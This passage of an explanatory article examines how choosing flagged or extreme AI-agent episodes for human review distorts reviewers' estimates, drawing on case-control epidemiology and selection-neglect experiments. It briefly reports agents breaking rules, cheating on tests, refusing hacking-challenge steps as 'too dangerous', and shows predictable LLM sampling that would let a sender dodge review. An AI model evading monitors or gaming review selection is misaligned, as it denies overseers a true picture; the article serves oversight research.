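# How choosing extreme episodes for human review distorts judgments about agent behavior

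## Agents, episodes and why reviewers are shown the extremes

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's order database. Businesses now run agents in customer service, programming and office work, and each run leaves a record of what the agent read, did and wrote. Teams have far more of these records than they can read, so they pick some for human review, very often the worst, the strangest or the ones an automated check scored highest. Reviewers then form an impression of the agent from the records they see, and that impression can differ from the agent's ordinary behavior. Estimating and reducing that difference is a sampling problem. Epidemiologists, survey statisticians and psychologists of judgment worked on versions of it long before AI agents were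 in use.

### Agents, policies and episodes

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that uses tools, makes decisions one after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to do its task. For example, a customer writes that a meal never arrived. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, finds that the courier marked it as delivered, asks the customer a question, and then issues or declines a refund. One complete run like this, with its actions, tool results and outcome, is an *episode*. Engineers also call it a trajectory, and they call the written record a trace or transcript.

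An episode's transcript may not match its outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, so someone who reads only the conversation could pass an episode that failed.

An agent's *policy* is its overall way of acting. This meaning is unrelated to a company's refund policy. In *CARE*, a technical report on a customer-service agent at the food-delivery business Keeta, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) write the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ, c), where hₜ is everything the agent has seen up to step t, c is the set of instructions and tools it works under, and aₜ is its next action. Applying the policy step after step to one customer with one order produces one episode.

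An agent restarted from the same point may act differently, because its outputs vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, which would succeed on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. A single episode is therefore one sample from the agent's policy. Most of what an organization wants to know about its agent concerns the policy, which it can only infer from the episodes it reads.

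Since people cannot read every episode, a program usually screens them first. This monitor is sometimes a plain text search, but more often a language model with a written rubric. It gives each episode a *monitor score*, a number for how suspicious or bad the episode looks, and flags those above a threshold. A high score is only a reason to look. At Keeta, where the score runs from 0 to 1, Jiang and colleagues separate suspicion from confirmation. A long dialogue or an unhappy customer may raise the score, but neither is enough to put a conversation in the high-confidence group, and a separate analysis and review decide whether the agent really failed.

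### How an episode reaches a reviewer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from agents based on nine models that attempted 71 hacking challenges. Someone reading ten a day would need 639 days to finish. Human reviewers therefore usually read only a selection, and there are several common ways to choose it.

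The simplest way to choose episodes is a random draw, which gives every episode the same chance. The draw needs an actual random number generator, because it is easy to get wrong if an AI system does it. In an experiment in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), agents had instructions to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, at random and regardless of content. When the requests carried no identifier, four models picked none out of 384. Across another 2,304 answers, the models picked 78, all of which followed a pattern in the request's identifier, such as a number divisible by 100. A sender who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could have avoided review altogether.

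Flags and top scores are the routes to review that depend on the monitor. A flag sends on every episode that scores above a fixed threshold, while a top-score queue sends on a fixed number of episodes, so its threshold varies. Both inherit the monitor's blind spots. Husain and Shankar (2025) write in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that a classifier favors the problems it can already detect. Some teams instead sort by a raw measurement, such as response time or the number of tool calls, but Husain and Shankar warn that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality.

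User reports also bring episodes to reviewers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends matching each report to its trajectory and ranking the reports by frequency and business impact. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but Anthropic describes such feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe issues. Some failures also give users no reason to complain, such as when a customer receives a refund by mistake.

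In testing, as opposed to live use, reviewers usually read a transcript because the agent failed a task. Dubois and colleagues describe a set of hacking challenges on which a model did unexpectedly badly. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had declined key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous". So the low scores partly reflected refusals, which are weak evidence about skill. A quick keyword search for phrases like "sorry" then found a few more refusals but missed other clear ones that were worded differently.

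Reviewers also choose episodes themselves, often while seeing which ones detectors have flagged. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a study of automatic detectors of agent behavior, a reviewer started with flagged traces, then added others, including clean ones, until the selection covered each kind of behavior. The study cautions that the resulting agreement figures describe the reviewed traces, not the full corpus.

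For generalizing, the important difference between these routes is each episode's chance of reaching the reviewer. A random draw produces a *probability sample*, in which every episode had a known, non-zero chance. A top-score queue produces an *extreme sample*, in which most episodes had no chance. An episode can also reach the reviewer through a complaint, but the chance of that is unknown.

### Why teams read the extremes

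Reviewers are shown extreme episodes mainly because random samples often miss rare behavior. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.5% of all its episodes, reviewed or not. This share is the *base rate*. A random sample of 200 episodes will contain one violation on average, but the probability that it contains none is 0.995^200, or about 37%. A team would have to read about 600 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

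A monitor changes this a great deal. In an invented example, an agent has completed 100,000 episodes, of which 500 are violations. The monitor flags the 1,000 episodes with the highest scores, and 300 of those are violations. The other 200 violations are among the 99,000 unflagged episodes.

| | Violations | Other episodes | Total | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
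| Unflagged | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 | 0.2% |
| All episodes | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

Two hundred episodes drawn from the flagged group will contain about 60 violations. A team would have to read 12,000 episodes drawn at random from the whole set to find as many. The flagged group is clearly the better source for anyone who needs examples of violations to fix a bug, write a clearer rule or train the next version of the agent.

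Extremes can also expose faults outside the agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a test in which agents act as an airline's customer-service staff. They began with tasks that almost no agent could do (success rates under 5%) and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. These tasks helped them write a rubric, which they applied with AI judges and manual checks. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding those 25 raised the average score, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

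As the table's last column shows, a reviewer who reads only flagged episodes sees a violation in 30% of them, sixty times the base rate. Selection alone produces this gap, even if every label is correct and the monitor is working as intended. The reviewer also never sees the 200 unflagged violations, which are 40% of the total and may be of a different kind from the ones the monitor catches. Whether people allow for this when they judge the agent is a question for psychology, and it is not safe to assume that they do.

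### What guidance on log analysis advises

Log analysis is the systematic study of these records. The fullest guide to it so far is by Dubois and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation group METR and several other bodies. CAISI contributed lessons from its own work on catching agents that cheat in tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

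Dubois and colleagues allow both random and "strategic" sampling when choosing what to read. Picking very high or very low scores is one of many strategic options. They also suggest sampling from each score category, from tasks where results varied a lot between attempts, and from cases that barely passed or barely failed. Reviewers should sample rare but important categories at a higher rate. For example, if mental health crises make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations, they should make up more than 5% of the conversations reviewers read. If a monitor reports only its positive detections, reviewers should also sample the non-detections, because they have no other way to find what it missed.

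Jiang and colleagues describe how the Keeta system divides its limited capacity for deep review, which is expensive. Some reviews go to the highest-scoring conversations among those with strong evidence of a defect. Others go to conversations near the screening threshold, where the screener's classifications are least certain, and the rest go to low-scoring or rare groups so that reviewers can still find new kinds of failure. They reject a pure top-score queue because it would "entrench the screener's historical bias", and a purely random one because it would use up expensive reviews on uninformative cases.

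Husain and Shankar recommend a similar mixture based on everyday software practice. They advise teams to explore broadly at first, rely more on targeted signals as they learn, and keep some random traces in every batch.

A mixed sample has different proportions from the traffic it came from, so its raw averages are misleading. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates the tradeoff with a workload that is 95% routine, 3% borderline and 2% defective. A natural sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one lowers a grader's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling 40 items of each kind gives a much steadier estimate, but the results then need reweighting to describe the real workload.

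All of this is sensible, though it rests more on experience than on trials. Dubois and colleagues say that much current knowledge comes from "informal experiments and anecdotal experience", and they list the right sample size for validating a monitor as an open question. They are firmer that exploration alone does not establish rigorous evidence, and that striking examples should be used to communicate a finding, never to support its conclusion.

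### Sampling by outcome, and four questions for a review

Reading only failures is a form of *outcome-based sampling*, which means choosing what to study by how it turned out. Medicine has relied on it for decades. In the late 1940s, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used it to study whether smoking was linked to lung cancer. According to a teaching case from the CDC, the US public health agency, they asked hospitals in and around London to report every patient admitted with a new diagnosis of lung cancer. Interviewers asked these patients about their smoking, and asked the same questions of patients who were in the same hospitals at the same time with other disorders.

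The case-control design suits rare diseases. Columbia University's teaching module *case control study* describes the alternative, following a whole population until enough people fall ill, as generally "prohibitively expensive". But the investigators had set the share of lung cancer patients among the people interviewed, so they could not use it to estimate how common the disease was in London. They could learn from the difference in smoking between the two groups, which is why they needed the second group.

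Whether an extreme sample is good enough also depends on what the team wants from it. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the purpose of an analysis sets its burden of proof. Reviews of agents mostly serve one of four purposes, each of which can be put as a question.

The frequency of this behavior is the share of all episodes that contain it, which is 0.5% in the invented example. The reviewer sees it in 30% of flagged episodes. That figure is accurate, but it measures how often the monitor's flags are right.

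Suppose reviewers want to know why violations happen, and most of the 300 flagged violations followed a tool error. To judge whether tool errors are a cause, they need to check how many harmless episodes also contained one. Doll and Hill built this kind of comparison into their study.

Extreme episodes are most suitable for review when the question is how bad an agent's behavior can get. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Such incidents are rare and easy to confirm by hand. A safety review may need only a few of them, and the effort should go into not missing any.

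A team may want to know whether an agent's behavior has changed after a fix, or whether a new version behaves differently from the old one. If reviewers always read the 1,000 highest-scoring episodes, they will see bad-looking episodes both before and after the fix, even if the violations have halved.

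## What people conclude from a selected sample

A reviewer who finds violations in 60 of 200 flagged episodes could still sensibly estimate how often the agent breaks the rule, but only by remembering that a monitor picked those episodes and allowing for the ones it left out. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do this, mostly with medical records, sports results and balls in urns. They use the term *selection neglect* for drawing conclusions from a selected sample as if it were random. In most of these experiments, people summarize what they see fairly accurately but go wrong because they do not ask how the sample was chosen.

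### Sampling by outcome and sampling by predictor

A standard problem in this research is to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. Suppose that 1% of women over forty have the disease, and that a mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. Of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and a positive result, and about 95 have a positive result without cancer, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or just under 8%. Fiedler and Plessner (2004) report in *Die Stichprobenfalle* ("The Sampling Trap") that laypeople and experts alike typically estimate between 50% and 80%.

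In *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments*, Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues (1999) proposed that the way people gather cases matters more than the difficulty of working with percentages instead of counts. Their participants drew individual records from a database with roughly these proportions until they felt ready to answer, so they never had to deal with percentages. Some searched by predictor, asking for women with a positive or a negative mammogram and then learning whether each one had cancer. Others searched by outcome, asking for women with or without cancer and then learning each one's mammogram result.

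Participants who searched by predictor gave quite accurate answers, while those who searched by outcome gave answers that were much too high. A typical participant in the outcome condition took every woman with cancer in the database and a similar number without it. In an evenly split sample, about 89% of the women with a positive mammogram will have cancer (80 out of every 89.6), because healthy women are so underrepresented. If someone takes all the cancer cases but only 5% of the others, each healthy woman in the sample represents 20 in the database and has to be counted as 20 in the estimate.

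The judgments were somewhat less extreme than the samples, so participants may have corrected slightly, or may just have been reluctant to give a very high number. Fiedler and colleagues also let participants choose between the two ways of searching, and in another experiment asked them to rate how suitable different ways were. The researchers concluded that people do not understand how their own sampling limits what they can infer.

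Familiarity with the subject does not seem to help much. Fiedler and Plessner gave 40 coaches of team sports a box of 100 cards, each describing one match of a football team, and asked them to estimate how often the team played well when a certain player took part. The player had taken part in 26 matches, and the team had played well in 7 of those, or 26.9%. Half the coaches had a box sorted by whether the player took part, and the other half had one sorted by whether the team played well. Each coach chose how many cards to draw, with a minimum of ten, and most stopped at around 15.

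| Share of the player's matches in which the team played well | Box sorted by player | Box sorted by result |
|---|---|---|
| In all 100 cards | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| In the cards that coaches drew, on average | 26.3% | 73.1% |
| In the coaches' own estimates, on average | 25.2% | 63.6% |

Although both boxes held the same 100 cards, the coaches with the second box also rated the player higher, at 3.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.24 from the others.

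Reviewers can easily misjudge agents when they select episodes by outcome. Suppose a team wants to know how often a tool error leads to a violation. If reviewers take 50 violations and 50 harmless episodes and look for tool errors in each, the share of tool-error episodes that end in a violation will look far too high, because violations are overrepresented in the sample. They could get the answer directly by taking all the episodes with a tool error and checking how each one ended.

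### Knowing the exact rule

Participants picked the women's records and the match cards themselves, but reviewers of agents more often receive a sample that something else has picked. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) studied this situation with students at the University of Valencia.

Each student faced a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red and the rest blue. The students knew that these three possibilities were equally likely. In each round, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It displayed every red ball it drew, but each blue ball with a probability of only 10%. The student then guessed the share of red balls in the urn and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each student played ten rounds with the same urn. One round was picked at random at the end, and a correct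 guess in that round earned 10 euros.

Three groups of 62 students differed only in their instructions. One group knew the exact rule for displaying balls. Another knew that the computer drew five balls and displayed only some of them, but didn't know the rule. The third was told that the number of balls displayed would vary between zero and five, but not that any were hidden.

The rule distorts the picture a great deal, as the averages for each urn make clear:

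| Red balls in the urn | Red balls displayed per round | Blue balls displayed per round | Red share of the balls on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 53% |
| 40% | 2.0 | 0.30 | 87% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 0.20 | 94% |

A student who treats the display as representative will tend to guess 60% whichever urn they have, since even the urn with the fewest red balls produces a display about half red. A student who knows the rule can count only the red balls, and two per round of five draws suggests the 40% urn.

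Students who knew the exact rule guessed 60% in 31.3% of cases, close to the one third of cases in which it was true. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60% in 53.1% of cases, and those who knew nothing about hidden draws did so in 56.6%. Telling students that some draws were hidden, without telling them the rule, therefore made very little difference.

The students' confidence is perhaps more worrying than their guesses. It rose over the ten rounds in every group and did not differ significantly between groups. Yet the students who did not know the rule had good reason to be suspicious, because they knew that no urn was more than 60% red and saw nearly all-red displays round after round. López-Pérez and colleagues calculated that by the end, the typical student's sample would have been almost impossible under random sampling.

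In the two groups without the rule, students who did well on a test of reflective reasoning took the display at face value more consistently than the others, so they were more likely to end up with an inflated belief. Students who had taken more statistics did no better than those who had taken less.

Most reviewers of flagged episodes are probably in the same position as the middle group: they know that a monitor chose what they are reading, but not what share of the ordinary episodes it left out. Knowing the exact rule would help them less than it helped the students, because the computer hid only blue balls, whereas a monitor also misses some violations. In the invented example, a reviewer who learns that the 300 violations came from the top 1,000 of 100,000 episodes can work out that the rate is at least 0.3%. But the reviewer can't tell from the flagged episodes that there were another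 200 violations, which bring the rate to 0.5%.

People can still misjudge a selected sample when they fully understand the rule used to select it. In an experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more of the numbers, favoring those on the same side of 100 as their guess. After a guess of "above", it showed all the remaining numbers over 100, and added lower ones only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could begin.

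Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. These four numbers average 130. Two more numbers are missing, and each must be 50, 70 or 90, so their expected average is 70. Including them lowers the best estimate to 110. A control group saw a 70 on the screen in place of each missing low number and a 130 in place of each missing high one, so it had the same information but did not need to infer anything. The two groups' estimates differed greatly, in the direction one would expect if people were leaving out the missing numbers.

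Enke found that participants mostly split into two groups rather than all making the same mild error. Among those with a stable way of answering, 87% either handled the missing numbers correctly or ignored them altogether. If reviewers divide in the same way, some members of a team will think an agent misbehaves in about a third of its episodes, others will think it almost never does, and the average of their estimates will match neither view.

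Some participants might have thought of the missing numbers but found the correction too hard. To test this, Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, but made every missing number exactly 70 for anyone who had guessed "above". The correction was as easy as before, but more people failed to make it, even though they spent longer on the task. The effort of dealing with the visible numbers seems to have kept people from thinking about the missing ones. In another version, the computer randomly chose which four of eight numbers to display, so there was no selection to correct for, and many participants still just averaged the four they could see.

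This probably explains why the Valencia students did so well once they knew the rule, since counting red balls takes little effort. López-Pérez and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that are simple enough. Reading an agent's transcript takes much more effort. If Enke is right about the cause, a reviewer trying to follow a 200-step episode is especially unlikely to think about the thousands of episodes that never reached the queue.

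Selection neglect can also make people too optimistic. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) used an investment game in which people could learn from the results of others' investments. Investors mostly put money into projects that look promising, so the results on view are better than those of projects in general. Participants showed strong selection neglect, which made them too optimistic. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, as one would expect if better investors screen out more of the bad projects.

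Something similar could happen in reverse with monitors. Suppose an engineer improves the monitor in the invented example, so that its 1,000 flags include 400 violations instead of 300. A reviewer who takes the flagged episodes at face value will see the share with violations rise from 30% to 40%, and may conclude that the agent has got worse even though it has not changed.

### Why warnings do so little

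There is little good evidence that telling reviewers their episodes are unusual corrects their judgments. In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett published a study of how people generalize from atypical cases. According to the summary in Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, participants encountered a vivid story about one person who abused the welfare system. Some were told that this person was typical of welfare recipients, and others that the person was atypical. Both groups came away with a less favorable attitude to welfare.

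Someone could reasonably think a little less of a program after learning that such abuse is possible at all, because an attitude is not an estimate of frequency. But the label should have affected how much people's attitudes changed. Roughly the same thing happens when a colleague forwards one alarming transcript with a note that the agent hardly ever does this.

More direct warnings have failed too. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) played recordings about four people applying for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, while applicant B had three of each. The recordings repeated some of B's good points and D's bad points, so listeners heard seven good and three bad remarks about B, but six good and four bad ones about D. Some of the 84 participants received an explicit warning not to let the repetitions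 mislead them, but the repetitions still biased their ratings.

In a later experiment, participants learned that the repetitions came from a flatmate who had a personal interest in the decision. This led them to adjust their ratings, though the psychologists describe the corrections as superficial. They also cite an earlier study of a stock-market game, in which some of the day's winning shares appeared on two television programs instead of one. Players came to prefer the shares they had seen more often, even after being warned that this could happen.

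Repetition can mislead agent reviewers, because one bad episode can reach them by several routes. The monitor flags it, the customer complains about it, and someone presents it at a meeting. Even a reviewer who knows these are all the same episode may get the impression that the problem is frequent.

More specific prompts have worked better. Enke's on-screen reminder to think about the numbers that participants could not see cut neglect by about half. Fiedler and Plessner pointed out to their coaches that the box held different numbers of blue and green cards, then asked them to answer again. For coaches whose box was sorted by result, the colors stood for good and bad team performances, and the average estimate dropped from 63.6% to 35.0%. Coaches with the other box got an equivalent hint and barely changed their answers, which were already about right.

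That is a big improvement from one sentence, but the hint was more specific than a general caution. The coaches could see how many cards of each color were in the box, and the hint directed them to those numbers, which were the ones they needed. Fiedler and Plessner are only cautiously optimistic. They say that similar attempts had worked less well in other studies, and that nobody knew whether people who had corrected one judgment would avoid the same mistake on a new problem.

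Researchers disagree about why people need this help. In his theoretical paper *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000), Klaus Fiedler, the psychologist behind the mammogram experiments, argues that people lack the ability to understand and control for how a sample arose. The Valencia results suggest that this claim is too strong, since students with no special training corrected almost perfectly once they had a simple and exact rule. López-Pérez and colleagues think that people who do not know the exact rule find the problem too uncertain to reason through, so they simplify it by acting as if there were no selection. They leave open whether people suspect a bias. In Enke's account, the missing cases never come to mind.

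Each of these explanations may be true of different people or tasks, but they lead to similar practical advice. A label such as "not representative" is unlikely to be enough, and reviewers need the selection rates in a form that makes the arithmetic easy.

### In defense of unequal samples

People may have a good reason to sample unequally if they want to know whether a difference exists rather than how large it is. *On the Accentuation of Contingencies* (Kareev and Fiedler, 2003) reanalyzes the experiments in which people could sample freely, as they did with the mammogram records. On this view, the participants acted as "sensitive research designers", choosing samples that exaggerated the relationship between the test and the disease and so made it easier to detect.

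Across all the coaches' cards, the team played well in 27% of the matches with the player and 3% of the matches without, a difference of 24 percentage points. Coaches whose box was sorted by player drew cards with an average difference of 23 points, close to the true difference. For coaches whose box was sorted by result, the average was 51 points. The team played well in only 9 of the 100 matches, so 15 cards drawn at random would include one or two of these, and a coach could easily see no pattern. Someone who deliberately looks for the good matches is much more likely to notice that the player took part in most of them.

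This is a good defense of how people sampled, but not of the answers they gave. The participants had to estimate a probability, and many took it directly from a sample that was suitable only for detecting a difference. The two tasks differ in the same way for agent reviewers. A sample with many violations may be the quickest way to discover that violations and tool errors tend to occur together, as long as nobody quotes the sample's percentages as facts about the agent.

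People tend to overestimate how often extreme events happen. Psychologists usually treat this as a flaw, but Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that it is a side effect of a sensible way to make decisions with limited time.

Their example is Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. The player has a 5/6 chance of a small thrill, worth +1, and a 1/6 chance of dying, which they value at −1,000,000,000. Suppose people decide by imagining a few possible outcomes and averaging how good or bad they are. If they imagine each outcome as often as it occurs, they will sometimes imagine only thrills and agree to play. To refuse at least 99.99% of the time, they would have to imagine 51 outcomes. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have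 an even chance of imagining it even once.

It is more efficient to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur, and then give each one less weight to make up for this. Statisticians call the technique importance sampling. Lieder and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when the chance of imagining an outcome *o* is proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − E[u]|

where p(o) is the outcome's real probability, u(o) is how good or bad it is, and E[u] is the average over all outcomes. For a gamble with only two outcomes, this formula always gives an even split, however rare one of them is. A person who followed it would imagine dying half the time, and would need only 14 imagined outcomes to be as safe as with the original 51. An even split is also close to what the participants in the mammogram study chose.

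Lieder and colleagues propose that people overestimate how often extreme events happen because an event leaves a stronger memory the further it was from what the person was used to. A gambler's single $1,000 win can therefore come to mind about as readily as more than a thousand $1 losses. In their model, the weights people apply afterwards only partly correct for this. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the more extreme people considered an event, the more they overestimated how often it happened.

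The model justifies reviewing extremes for some purposes but not others. When people are deciding whether to let an agent control something dangerous, it makes sense for them to think about the worst episodes far more often than those episodes occur. But the method depends on the weights, and people who leave them out will misjudge the frequency. Selection and memory may also compound each other, which the model was not designed to address. A monitor has already tilted the sample of flagged episodes toward the extreme, and if reviewers best remember the most shocking of those, their impression a week later will be more extreme than the queue itself.

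### People judging agents from chosen scenes

The strongest evidence in favor of selected samples comes from research on people judging artificial agents. These agents learned by trial and error, through rewards, to play simple games or steer simulated cars, and were not language models. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) aimed to help people decide when to trust such an agent by showing them how it acts when its choice of action really matters.

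They call these situations critical states. On an empty highway, a car can drift slightly left or right without consequence, but if the car in front brakes suddenly, the choice of action is crucial. To find such moments automatically, they used a quantity Q(s, a), which the system learns during training and which estimates the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. A situation is critical if the best available action scores much higher than the average one:

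maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a) > t

where *t* is a threshold that the researchers set. They ran each driving policy for 10,000 time steps and took the most critical 10% of situations. They then sorted these into ten groups of similar scenes and picked the most critical scene from each.

Sixty people recruited online judged two driving policies. The better policy crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640. The worse policy also failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. One group saw the ten critical scenes from each policy, another saw randomly chosen scenes, and a third watched a one-minute recording of each policy. Participants then rated how much they trusted each policy and how likely they would be to take over the steering in a set of new traffic situations.

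People who saw random scenes rated the two policies about the same. Those who saw the critical scenes tended to favor the better policy, and said they would take over significantly more often from the worse one. Neither of the other groups made that distinction. Huang and colleagues thus found that a deliberately unrepresentative sample led to better judgments about a policy than a random sample did, which is evidence against showing reviewers only random episodes.

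The study was small, though, with only about 20 people in each group. The advantage of critical scenes was clear for decisions about taking over (p = 0.005) but weak for the question about trust (p = 0.1). Participants did not have to estimate how often either policy crashed, so we don't know whether those who saw critical scenes would have got that right. Ten scenes would hardly have been enough to distinguish crash rates as close as one in 700 and one in 640.

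Huang and colleagues chose scenes by how much was at stake, not by how badly the car drove, which is closer to sampling by predictor than by outcome. Participants saw the policy handle some difficult moments well and others badly, and those who saw critical scenes were less inclined to take over from either policy. A queue of the highest monitor scores, by contrast, leaves out most of the difficult moments that went well.

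A smaller experiment in the same work, with 72 people and the video game Pong, fits the research on selection neglect, because participants noticed a visible mistake much more readily than a missing scene. Their trust fell sharply when one of the scenes showed an obviously wrong move. In another version, the set of scenes lacked a situation that should have been there, which implied that the policy did not recognize it as critical. Trust did not fall significantly in that case, although there were weak signs that participants became more willing to take over.

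How much people learn from chosen scenes also depends on how they generalize from them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two methods of prediction. A person might infer the agent's goal and predict its actions from that, or expect it to do what it did in the most similar scene. In computer simulations, predictions were usually worse when the scenes were chosen to suit one method and the simulated viewer used the other. Their experiment with 147 people suggested that humans use different methods in different settings, so scenes that are informative in one setting may not be in another.

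*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), a larger and more recent study, deals with changes to an agent. Its 280 participants trained an agent that collected colored balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. Over five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then proposed an updated policy, which could be better or worse than the old one. In most conditions, participants watched the old and new policies side by side before deciding which to keep. Depending on the condition, they watched them on the board where they had given their corrections, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and got every update automatically.

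The researchers then checked whether people had kept the policy with the better average score over 18 boards. Those who saw the board with the biggest difference did best overall. Their advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. They judged 72.7% of these updates correctly, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again. The two groups differed little on updates that helped.

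Solomon and colleagues warned all participants beforehand that an update could make the agent worse, but many still assumed that it had helped. This is another case in which a general warning had little effect. Participants also could not tell how useful their evidence was, since they were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations whichever board they saw.

The result supports the view that selected samples are good for detecting a difference. The participants had to say which of two policies was better, and a board that exaggerates the gap makes this easier. Such a board could also mislead them. If an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses ten on the 18th, its average score rises, but the board with the largest difference shows it doing worse. In this game the largest difference evidently favored the better policy most of the time, but it might not do so with a different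 agent or a rarer kind of failure.

None of these studies tested people reading transcripts from language-model agents. Those transcripts are much longer than a driving scene, and their reviewers often know the agent well. This might make them better at allowing for selection, though the coaches' knowledge of team sports did not protect them. A direct test would not be difficult to set up. Reviewers would read the same number of episodes from an agent whose violation rate the experimenters had already measured. Some would get flagged episodes with no explanation, some the same episodes with the exact selection rates, and some a random draw. All would then estimate how often the agent breaks the rule and say how sure they were.

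## What extreme episodes can and cannot show

In the invented example, a reviewer who reads all 300 flagged violations learns a good deal about the agent, but not how often it breaks the rule. Some conclusions need only one episode, and an extreme sample is the quickest way to reach them. Political scientists have argued for decades about which conclusions these are, because they also often study a few striking cases, such as revolutions, chosen for their outcomes.

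### What one episode can prove

One confirmed violation proves that the agent can break the rule, no matter how many other episodes are harmless. An agent may still be able to break the rule even after a long run without violations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained language models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

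Anyone who searches for the worst of 10,000 answers to a request will also find the worst mistakes of the grader, in this case an automated judge. A judge that wrongly labeled one safe answer in 10,000 harmful would find at least one "harmful" answer to about 63% of the requests, even if the model never complied. This judge was evidently more accurate than that, since it found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. Still, a person should check an extreme episode before anyone treats it as proof.

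The worst confirmed episode also sets a lower limit on how much harm the agent can do. If the agent once refunded $4,000 for a $40 meal, the company knows its controls allowed a refund that large, though the next one could be larger. The episode with the highest monitor score may be the most blatant violation rather than the most expensive one, so it helps to sort episodes by refund amount as well.

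Extreme episodes can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had listed, and sometimes how those failures happen. Suppose the courier-tracking tool times out, the agent takes the missing answer as proof that the meal never arrived, and it issues a refund that the rule forbids. The reviewer can then test this as a possible mechanism. The transcript is good evidence about this one episode, but it doesn't show whether time-outs explain the other violations.

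### Why a shared feature is weak evidence of a cause

Reviewers who find the same feature in many failures will naturally suspect that it is the cause. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, criticized political scientists for reasoning this way about economic growth. They had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and had weak or tightly controlled trade unions. Many concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow.

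Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (banned or fully controlled unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample, it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones.

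The East Asian result matters because researchers can select by outcome without meaning to. The group was defined by region, but its economies had grown unusually fast. A team that reviews only late-night episodes because most complaints come from them has a similar problem.

In the invented example, suppose that 450 of the 500 violations followed a tool error. What this says about tool errors depends entirely on how common they are in the 99,500 harmless episodes:

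| Harmless episodes with a tool error | Violation rate after a tool error | Violation rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.45% | 4.8% |

The same 500 violations are consistent with every row of the table. Episodes with tool errors could have a much higher risk of a violation, the same risk, or a lower one, perhaps because the agent is more careful after an error. A reviewer who read all 500 could not tell which is true without a comparison group like the one Doll and Hill used.

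Failures alone also can't show that a condition is *sufficient*, meaning that it always leads to the outcome. Even in the first row, about 96% of the episodes with a tool error ended harmlessly. Those episodes show that a tool error isn't sufficient for a violation, but a reviewer who reads only violations never sees them.

### When failures alone are enough

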